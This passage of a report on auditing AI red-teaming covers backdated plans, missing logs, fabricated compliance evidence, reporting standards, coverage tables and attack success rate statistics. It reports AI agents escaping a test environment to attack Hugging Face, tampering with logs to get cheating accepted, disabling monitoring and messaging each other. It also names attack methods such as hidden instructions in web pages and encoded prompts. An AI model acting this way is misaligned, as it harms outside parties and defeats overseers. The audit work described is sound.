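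### Other failures and the traces they leave

A team that forgot to write a plan may write one afterwards. The file's creation date or its contents can reveal this. A plan dated February is suspect if it names a model version from March, as is a plan that calls for exactly 387 attempts when the team made 387. Changing a plan during an exercise is often sensible, provided that the team keeps the old version and records the reason. By sending each plan, or a cryptographic hash of it, to an outside party before testing starts, a developer can later show that the plan was not written afterwards.

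Logs are often missing for ordinary reasons. If the hypothetical developer deletes serving logs after 90 days and the auditor comes once a year, about nine months of evidence will be gone. Repairs can also destroy evidence. In July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt an internal service that the company's agents had misused. According to OpenAI, a side effect was that the rebuild cleared the messages the agents had left for one another there. Enough evidence survived elsewhere for the company to date the first message to 12 May, but organisations should copy evidence before making repairs.

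The model under test may also interfere with the records. Greenblatt (2026), one of the incident's outside investigators, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to get their cheating accepted. Developers should therefore store logs where neither the testers nor the model can alter them.

An auditor can detect selective publication by comparing the system card with the full list of runs. A team might run the same attacks on five trial versions and publish only the lowest success rate, or publish only the results with every filter switched on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that publishing only filtered results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed its safeguards. They also cite research showing that companies have tested several variants of a model to get better scores on general-ability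 benchmarks. They do not claim that this has happened in safety testing, but an auditor can check for it by counting the versions in the serving log.

If testing finished after the release decision, some transcripts will be dated later than the committee's minutes. A committee can reasonably approve a release on condition that the remaining tests go well, but somebody should then confirm in a second dated record that they did. The invented developer's procedure sets a deadline relative to the release but not to the decision, so the committee could have approved version 7B on 10 March, a day before the testers finished, without breaking any of the five criteria.

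### Evidence made from a template

Records can also be invented. In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing compliance audits such as SOC 2, of doing this on a large scale. In *Delve*, the group, which calls itself DeepDelver, alleged that the company gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never took place, and that auditors signed the resulting reports without properly checking them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group based its claims on a leaked spreadsheet and said that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were almost identical.

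Inc. reports that Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. That is a fair answer to part of the accusation, since auditors have good reasons to use stock wording and two companies with the same controls may end up with very similar descriptions. But templates would not explain evidence of a meeting that nobody held. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

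An auditor of red teaming can look for the same warning signs. Software can compare the text of all 240 exercise reports from the invented developer in minutes. Identical descriptions of what the testers found, or the same number of hours in 30 reports, would need explaining, though identical headings and descriptions of method would not. The auditor would then check whether the testers' accounts were active on the dates in question and whether the serving log contains their prompts. Fabricating a report takes a few minutes, but fabricating thousands of varied conversations that match a separate system's logs is much harder.

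### What developers disclose about the version they tested

Outsiders can seldom carry out these checks, so they depend on what developers publish. STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for what a developer should report about its tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmarks rather than red teaming, but most of its criteria apply to both.

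The criterion on versions is the most useful here. At a minimum, the developer should say which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether the usual safeguards were on. If it tested only other versions, it earns full credit by also estimating how their abilities differ from those of the released model. In the standard's sample answer, an imaginary developer timestamps two versions to the second and identifies the later one as the public release.

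Some developers disclose how the version they tested compares with the one they released. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests on the version it released. OpenAI disclosed the version mismatch in its GPT-5.3-Codex campaigns and estimated the effect. An auditor should be careful with such estimates, because differences between versions can affect scores in either direction. McCaslin and colleagues observe that earlier versions are often less capable than the released one, but that a model with safeguards sometimes scores higher than the same model without them, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages its abilities.

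STREAM also covers several other records in the table. The developer should describe who graded the answers, whether the graders knew which answers came from a model, and how often they disagreed. If a model did the grading, the developer should say whether it compared the model's grades with human experts' grades. If possible, the developer should state in advance what result would prove its conclusion wrong. It should also report how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before release. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation. An auditor with access to the logs would be well placed to provide this confirmation.

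Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report partly met each of 16, and none met the other seven. No report contained a sample question from the tests, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have overturned its conclusions. For each report's best-documented test, o3's at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Claude's 11 of 23 and Gemini's 5 of 19.

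A missing detail about a test can hide a difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of practical virology, so the newer model seemed no more capable. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation to use the stricter one only after OpenAI's report on o3 came out. But a reader who didn't know that OpenAI's format made the test easier would have missed an improvement in a dangerous ability.

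All three reports came out before STREAM, and the three people who scored them had helped write the standard. They also chose companies that were already among the most open. The scores therefore give little idea of how a typical developer reports, or of what these companies publish now. STREAM measures only reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion with false statements. An auditor can use it as a list of statements to check.

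### What Anthropic found when it checked itself

In October 2024 Anthropic published the results of its first review of whether it had followed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists several lapses. The company had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where staff should record changes to its provisional evaluations. In some tests the model might have performed slightly better with standard techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers.

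Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It had used the three-day delay to improve the evaluations, and the models were still well short of the thresholds that would have required stronger safeguards. That judgement seems reasonable, although it is the company's own. For an auditor, the unclear recording is the more serious lapse. If staff do not know where to note a change, an auditor may be unable to tell an approved test from an improvised one, whereas anybody can check a delay against a written schedule.

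The company concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them. More flexible rules make some sense if a rigid deadline would have forced it to use worse tests. But they are also harder to break, so an auditor would want the better tracking first.

Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models, with some redactions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it aims to have credible, independent outsiders review them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of these reports revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms for 11 months, from the filters' introduction in May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133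 million exchanges. The 133 million figure counts unfiltered exchanges, not attempts to build a weapon.

An auditor could compare the serving log with a safety filter's log to look for exchanges that the filter never processed. If the serving log for one month contains 12 million exchanges and the filter's log contains 10 million, somebody has to explain the other 2 million. The same comparison for a single red-teaming exercise would show whether the safeguards the red team listed as active processed any of its prompts.

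### Whether the developer tested safely

The records should also show whether an exercise put anybody at risk. If the testers removed a model's safeguards, the auditor should check what protections the developer used instead, but should not treat the removal itself as a fault. The invented developer's five criteria do not cover such risks, and the auditor would report this as a weakness in the procedure.

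OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the models escaped an environment that was supposed to isolate them. Red teaming the same models would have called for the same precautions, although this test was not a red-teaming exercise.

Before an exercise starts, someone with the authority to accept the risk should authorise it by signing a document that names the systems the model may touch and the safeguards the team will switch off. A developer can authorise attacks only on its own systems or on those whose owners have agreed. Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target, so nobody at OpenAI could have authorised what the models did there.

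The auditor also needs evidence that the test environment was isolated. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment, but the models combined several previously unknown flaws. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence of isolation if the model is a better hacker than whoever tested the environment. The auditor should ask which model or team tried to break out, when, and what has changed in the environment since.

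OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. An auditor therefore needs a list of the exercises that the monitor covered, and evidence that the model could not switch it off. According to the complaint quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

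Warnings also have to reach somebody who can stop the test. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the immediate fault, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If an alert reached a member of staff at 14:00 and nobody had shown by 14:30 that it was false, an auditor should find a pause in the log at about that time. The auditor should also check who approved each restart and what they knew about earlier warnings.

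On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

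OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they should not have. This may bear on whether the suit is fair to OpenAI, but it does not rebut the allegation that the company broke its own rules. No court has ruled on the claims.

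The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI learned of the attack. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. It later said that an alert on 19 July had led it to the agents, and that it linked them to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. The state alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Dated alerts and messages between the two companies should settle this. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all such records (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

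An investigator who wants to know why the models behaved this way needs more than old records. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or the original test environments, interview staff and search the training data. An auditor checking whether OpenAI followed its testing rules would need less access, but would still need the transcripts and interviews.

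The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number means little without records of the individual cases, so an auditor would want OpenAI's definition of losing control and, for each case, the date, the time of the first alert, and the name of whoever stopped the run.

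## Checking claims about which risks and attacks were covered

The logs of a red-teaming exercise show what the testers tried but not what they could have tried, and a claim of coverage depends on both. If a developer states that it "covered the main risks", the auditor has to ask for the full list of those risks, because without it nobody can call the claim true or false. A team that tested five risks covered all of a list of five, but only a quarter of a list of 20.

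Spelda and Stritecky point out that nobody can try every possible input, so no list of risks and attacks will be complete. But an auditor can determine how much of a stated list the team tested and whether the list was reasonable.

### Building the list

The auditor should draft a list of risks and attacks before reading the team's results, because reading them first makes it easy to overlook whatever the team overlooked. Published taxonomies are a convenient start. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, name two of the best known, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and the generative AI profile from NIST, the American standards institute. They also report a common criticism that such lists are too general to use without adapting them to the places and people a product serves.

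Threat descriptions make the entries more specific. Meta's safety framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, includes a scenario in which AI breaks into a fully patched company network from start to finish without human help, for instance to demand a ransom. An auditor can infer that testing this scenario requires giving a model hacking tools and enough time to use them, and that asking a chatbot to explain ransomware would not test it.

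Past incidents reveal risks that nobody had thought to list. After the attack on Hugging Face, the list for any model with hacking skills should include attempts to escape the test environment. The auditor should check whether an incident happened before the team planned its tests, since the team could not have learned from a later one.

The last source is the product. Suppose the developer in the example sells an assistant that reads uploaded files and web pages, accepts images, and works in English and Spanish. Each feature gives an attacker another way to attack the assistant. The auditor can list these features using the product's documentation and release settings rather than the red team's plan.

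The developer will reasonably leave some entries out, but it should record why. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of 12 companies monitor only two to four risk areas in their frameworks, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for explaining what they excluded. Cohere said it rejected some risks, including models that copy themselves, because it considered the research on their likelihood immature. That is a weak reason, because poor evidence about a risk does not make the risk small, but stating it lets outsiders challenge it. If the developer never promised to test an entry, leaving it out may be a weakness in the procedure but is not a deviation from it.

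### The dimensions of coverage

A risk area alone says little about a test. The auditor also needs to know how the testers attacked, and what system they attacked.

| Dimension | What the auditor records | A gap that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk area | The harm the testers tried to cause | Fraud against one customer, if the team thinks only about disasters |
| Attack method | How they tried to cause it | Instructions hidden in a web page |
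| Language | The language of the prompts and answers | A language the product supports but no tester reads |
| Input type | Text, images, sound or files | A request the model refuses in text but accepts in a picture |
| Conversation length | The number of messages | Refusals that weaken late in a long conversation |
| Tools and autonomy | What the model could operate, and for how long without a person | A team tests a chatbot, but customers receive an agent |
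| Safeguards | Which ones the team switched on | A weakness in the model that a filter concealed |
| Attacker | Skill, time and money | A specialist with months to spend |

Teams can easily neglect the attacker's resources, because a tester with only an afternoon tends to try only what an attacker could do in that time. The EU's Code of Practice, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires developers to use test methods that match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

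If a developer offers retraining as a service or lets people download the model, a test that uses only prompts leaves out one of the easiest attacks, which is to retrain the model. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to break a model's safety training.

Even a modest list produces too many combinations to test them all. The invented developer has five risk areas and four classes of attack, which make 20 combinations. Two languages, two input types, safeguards on or off and three levels of attacker raise the number to 480. At 100 attempts per combination, that is 48,000 attempts. The three testers from the seventh release made 50 attempts a day between them, so they would need 960 working days.

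Software testers often try each pair of settings together at least once, which takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. The developer could keep its 20 combinations and rotate the language, input type and other settings within them, so that it tests Spanish with every risk area and every class of attack. This would still miss a weakness that appears only when three particular settings occur together.

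### A coverage table

The invented developer states in the system card for its ninth release that its red team achieved "full coverage". The plan called for 100 attempts in each of the 20 combinations, or cells. The auditor counts the attempts in the logs.

| Risk area | Single plain request | Long conversation | Encoded text | Instructions hidden in a file or web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 180 | 120 | 40 | 0 |
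| Biological and chemical weapons | 150 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 140 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful actions by agents | 60 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The developer based its claim of "full coverage" on the fact that the team tested all five risk areas. The auditor can confirm that the team "carried out tests in each of the five risk areas", which is what the scope criterion requires, but should add that this does not support the claim of full coverage.

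Only 11 of the 20 cells contain any attempts. The auditor could write, "We found no record of testing in nine of the 20 planned combinations", and list the nine. Four of them involve hidden instructions, which is a serious gap for a product that reads web pages. The auditor should not suggest that the model is unsafe in these cells, because nobody has evidence either way.

Six cells, or 30 per cent, reached the planned 100 attempts. The auditor would report that the team "completed the planned effort in six of 20 combinations" and ask why the team stopped early in another five. Attempts in those five cells still count as evidence, and any weakness they exposed is real. Whether even 100 failed attacks would prove much is a separate statistical question.

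The total also overstates coverage. The team planned 2,000 attempts and made 1,000, but 200 of those were surplus attempts in cells that already had 100. Surplus attempts don't make up for missing ones elsewhere, because extra attempts at getting help with cyberattacks do not test the risk of self-harm. The team therefore completed only 800 of the planned attempts, or 40 per cent rather than 50.

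These percentages also depend on how the developer divides the table into cells, even when the testing is the same. If the developer merged plain requests and encoded text into one category, and long conversations and hidden instructions into another, the table would have ten cells, each with at least some attempts, and the developer could report 100 per cent. If the auditor split each of the original cells by language and all the attempts were in English, 11 of 40 cells would contain attempts, or about 28 per cent. The auditor should therefore use the categories in the plan approved before testing, say so if they are too broad, and publish the table beside any percentage.

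### Hours, expertise and deadlines

A second table should accompany the coverage table and list the hours spent on each cell and the testers' relevant expertise, because an attempt can be a prompt pasted in a few seconds or the result of a week's preparation. Suppose the 110 long conversations about biological and chemical weapons took 11 hours, or six minutes each, and none of the testers had studied biology or chemistry. That would be enough conversations to meet the plan, but the testers would have had little time to develop an attack and may not have recognised a dangerous answer.

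Deadlines affect which cells stay empty. Completing the 1,200 missing attempts at 50 a day would take 24 working days. A team with a week left will tend to choose attacks that are quick to set up. The table fits that pattern, since 630 of the 1,000 attempts were single plain requests. The auditor should compare the time the team asked for with the time it got.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Its sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, whereas testers of the newer o3 had days. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding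 misuse tests, which involve retraining a model on specialised data, only on older and less capable models.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The company also said that no standard required the retraining tests and that it documented its methods openly. Automation is a fair answer to the complaint that testing lasted only days, since a computer can make in an hour the attempts that would take a person weeks. It does not answer the complaint about retraining, because testing one attack faster does not cover another attack that was never tested.

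Published testing periods for outside testers vary. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists those available up to April 2026. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of the results. METR had a week with GPT-4.5, about three weeks with o3 and three weeks with GPT-5. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. Many testing periods are never published, so the list cannot establish a trend, but it shows that short periods continued well after the Financial Times report.

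Testers told Axios much the same in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Some had days to test where they once had weeks, and many shared a single connection to the model with a usage cap. If five teams equally shared a limit of 1,000 prompts a day, each could send 600 in three days, enough to fill only six of the 20 cells in the invented developer's table. An auditor should therefore ask for usage limits as well as dates.

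Cost can limit coverage in the same way. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten of them could cost $1 million before anyone ran the test. Developers may therefore test well against amateur attackers but hardly at all against well-funded ones.

Accounts from inside OpenAI suggest that release dates still put pressure on testing. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next, reports that two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. They were told that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI took such concerns seriously and had slowed some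 development. In October David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. Neither account shows which tests the company shortened or skipped, but an auditor with the plans and logs could find out.

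Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more time lets testers design methods for the particular model, find faults in their own tests and run them again. Longer testing also occupies the developer's staff and can delay a release. Testers can say when they have too little time. Apollo Research received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its launch, judged that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. An auditor should record this as an untested area, not as a test that found no problems.

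### What a wider group of testers can find

Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams struggle to cover risks and attacks adequately for reasons that more testing time would not fix. Staff may know too much about the system to approach it as an outsider would. They tend to use the company's categories of harm, and they may have similar backgrounds. Kennedy and colleagues describe three public exercises from late 2024 that were meant to address these problems.

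The first round was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant invent facts and a television guide reveal plot endings. The organisers drew a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers. At a security conference, this team then attacked office software from four companies, using six categories of risk from NIST's profile.

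In the pilot, plot endings stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information (NIST, 2025). This let members of the public test safely, but a model might be more or less likely to reveal a medical record than the ending of a television series. The auditor should therefore record the exercise under "plot endings" and count it towards privacy only if someone has shown that the results also hold for private information.

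The third exercise, in Singapore, has the most detailed results. Before it began, 54 experts in language and culture from nine Asian countries discussed which stereotypes mattered in their own countries, starting from nine categories in an American benchmark. The Indian group ranked caste first, although it was not one of the nine categories. The Vietnamese group pointed out that age bias in Vietnam tends to be against young people. A team working only from the American list could have tested every category on it without testing for caste.

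The experts then put everyday questions to four models and flagged answers they considered biased. Trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of the flagged answers, 69.4 per cent of them in regional languages, according to *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), a report by IMDA, which organised the exercise. Reviewers accepted 67.2 per cent of flagged answers in those languages and 49.2 per cent in English. These percentages cover only answers that testers chose to flag, so they do not show how often the models gave biased answers. The testers' fluency may also explain some of the difference in acceptance rates.

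The scoring also affected coverage. A tester earned three points for producing a biased answer with one prompt, two points with two prompts and one point with three. Of the successes, 86.1 per cent took a single prompt. The scoring was sensible because the organisers wanted short examples for a future benchmark, but an auditor would have to mark long conversations as untested.

A second Singapore exercise, in January 2026, came closer to producing a coverage table. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from the same seven simulated applications in English and in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates, as shares of all attempts, for four types of attack.

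| Type of attack | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent in wording or dialect | 48 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Altering or encoding the characters | 22 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Using politeness, authority or local custom | 38 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Setting a task that displaces the rules | 46 per cent | 47 per cent |

Switching language more than doubled the success rate for one type of attack, barely changed it for another and lowered it for a third. An auditor therefore cannot fill an empty cell by assuming that Spanish results will resemble English ones, or that they will be worse by some fixed amount. Results in one regional language were also a poor guide to results in another. Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, then tried Vietnamese prompts on applications in other languages, such as Malay, with much less success.

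The applications were puzzles built on two fairly small models, so the rates are weak evidence of how leading products would perform. The rates also illustrate why an auditor should read the numbers before the description. IMDA writes that the English applications could "effectively identify" the intent behind attacks of the first type, though nearly half of those attacks worked.

The three exercises that Kennedy and colleagues describe show that people with local knowledge add entries to the list of risks and attacks to test, and find problems under those entries. None of the exercises compared public testers with an in-house team given the same system and the same number of hours, and they do not show how many of the problems the developers had already found. An auditor could check this by comparing the public results with the internal findings.

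### What automation adds and misses

Automated attacks are good at covering many combinations of test conditions. A program can run each prompt in every supported language, with the safeguards on and off, for far less than the cost of human testers. Repeating a prompt under the same conditions is useful too, because the Singapore testers saw identical prompts fail once and succeed another time. Automation can also find attacks that people are unlikely to think of. Spelda and Stritecky describe a search method for finding strings of text that, when added to a forbidden request, get several models to comply.

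An automated attack program tests only for the harms named in its instructions. It also needs a judge that can interpret the model's answers. In the first Singapore exercise, a model accepted a tester's false and insulting explanation of a Thai idiom about older women. A judge that could not interpret the idiom would probably have passed the response.

Automation also makes coverage figures easy to inflate. The hypothetical developer could generate its 1,200 missing attempts overnight and report that all 20 cells met the plan. This would be an improvement if the program tried many different approaches, but the developer would have learned little if the program reworded one failed request 100 times in each cell. The auditor should report human and automated attempts separately, and read a sample from each cell to see how many distinct approaches it contains.

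Majumdar and colleagues think that established frameworks could structure and automate much of what is now called red teaming. That would free people for work that needs judgement, such as recognising a new kind of harm or understanding how a particular community would use the product. A developer that uses automation only to shorten the schedule doesn't get that benefit.

### Leaving room for an open search

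Some red-teamers would object to using a coverage table. Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, which should begin before anyone builds the system by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. A coverage table has no cell for that question. A table can also make testing worse, because testers who know that an auditor will count cells have a reason to drop a promising lead and move on to the next empty cell.

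A table does have the limits the objection describes, but without one, outsiders would have to trust the team's claim that it had looked widely. The developer can keep the table and reserve part of the effort for unscripted testing. OpenAI says it already sets up some outside work as open-ended testing, in which teams use their own methods. A framework outline from METR (2025) also includes open-ended tests meant to discover unexpected behaviour.

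Unscripted testing still needs a record, and NIST's questionnaire for its public testers is a good model because it takes a few minutes and does not restrict what they try. Testers report how many attacks they made, how many worked and how much effort this took. They also report whether they began with a strategy, how they changed it, and whether they produced any harm outside the assigned scenario. The last answer matters most for coverage because it can add new entries to the list.

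Suppose the invented developer reserves 40 of a release's 200 tester hours for this. The auditor would use log-ins and transcripts to check that the team spent the 40 hours, and would report how the team divided them, perhaps 25 on fraud, 10 on agents and 5 on ideas that led nowhere. Those last five hours are not a fault. It would be more worrying if managers had moved all 40 hours to the scripted tests when the deadline approached.

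A successful open search can make the coverage figure fall. If a tester in the ninth release discovers that spoken instructions get past the safeguards against fraud, the developer should add a fifth class of attack to its table. Coverage then drops from 55 per cent (11 of 20 cells) to 48 per cent (12 of 25), although the team has done more testing. The auditor should report both figures and explain the change, so that the developer has no reason to leave the new attack out of the table.

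## What attack success rates and clean results can support

For its tenth release, the invented developer's team tries 300 times to get the final version of the model to help with fraud, and every attempt fails. The developer reports an attack success rate of zero in the system card and calls the model "resistant to fraud". An auditor can confirm the zero from the logs, but whether that result justifies the description depends on how varied the attempts were, how reliable the judge was, and how hard a real attacker would try.

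### What the rate counts

Before calculating an attack success rate, the developer has to decide how to count attacks and successes. Suppose it tries each of 50 harmful requests 10 times. The same 500 transcripts can produce different rates, depending on those decisions.

| What the developer counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first try at each request | 1 of 50 | 2 per cent |
| Every try | 15 of 500 | 3 per cent |
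| Requests that worked at least once and gave usable help | 4 of 50 | 8 per cent |
| Requests that worked at least once | 10 of 50 | 20 per cent |

Each of these can be a reasonable measure, but a developer that chose among them after seeing the results could report either 2 or 20 per cent. The auditor should look for the counting rule in the dated plan. Outsiders often cannot find this rule. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues reviewed published attacks and found that researchers often defined their rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the code they released.

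The rate also depends on which requests the team chose. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large study of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to ignore its safety training. One of the prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The jailbreak study had reported success rates above 80 per cent in this category for two OpenAI models, which is weak evidence that the models were unsafe. A developer can also get a misleadingly low rate by choosing requests so blatant that any model would refuse them.

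An attack success rate depends on how success is defined. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people grade responses from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or above as harmful. That included partial help with heavy caveats, and instructions that would fail in practice. A developer worried about biological weapons might count only answers that would really help somebody build one. That definition would give a lower rate for the same responses, so the auditor needs the definition as well as the rate.

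### When two rates can be compared

Developers often use attack success rates to claim that a new model is safer than the last one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

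A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own attack and 31 per cent for a rival attack. Its own attack drew 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising one, while the rival got a single answer. A request with a 1 per cent chance of working each time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. The gap between the two success rates therefore cannot show which attack was better.

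Repeating a request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues set a Llama 2 model to give highly varied answers and sent it each unmodified request 50 times. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88 per cent on that model, though with a different judge.

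Even when two teams count in the same way, the judge may make different errors on their models. In an example from the same paper, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's responses correctly. Yet it reports success rates of 46 per cent for one system and 60 per cent for the other, because it misses more successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. One published attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 24 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40 per cent, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent.

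Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists attack success rates from the security company Gray Swan for attacks that put hidden instructions in prompts. The rates were 2.3 and 2.5 per cent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, and 94.3 per cent for a model from Nvidia. If all the models faced the same test, chance and judge error are unlikely to explain the gap between the Google and Nvidia models. The difference between the two Gemini models is too small to rank them. With 1,000 attempts on each, it would amount to two successes.

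### No successes in 300 attempts

The auditor can treat these attempts in the same way as the sample of 59 exercise records. If they are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the upper 95 per cent limit is the value of p that gives 300 failures in a row a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

A shortcut for clean results is to divide three by the number of attempts, which gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Here 3/300 is 1 per cent, so the developer can say that the success rate for attempts like these is probably below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. The developer would need 3,000 clean attempts to lower the limit to 0.1 per cent.

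The calculation fails if the attempts resemble one another. Suppose the auditor finds from the transcripts that the team wrote 30 requests in ten versions each. If the model refuses one version of a request for a fake invoice, it will probably refuse the other nine, so they add less information than nine new requests would.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-family correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if the result of one version gives no clue to the results of the others, and 1 if all ten versions always give the same result. With m attempts in each family, the design effect shows how many times larger the sample would have to be to make up for the resemblance:

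Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 300/5.5, or 55, independent attempts. The upper limit becomes 3/55, or about 5.5 per cent.

This is an approximation, and other reasonable models of the clustering would give somewhat different limits. The larger problem is that the auditor cannot estimate the correlation from a clean result, because every attempt failed and the outcomes do not vary. The auditor could estimate it from an earlier exercise in which some versions of the same requests worked. Otherwise the auditor should report the limit as a range, from 1 per cent if the versions were independent to 10 per cent if they were interchangeable and the team had in effect made only 30 attempts.

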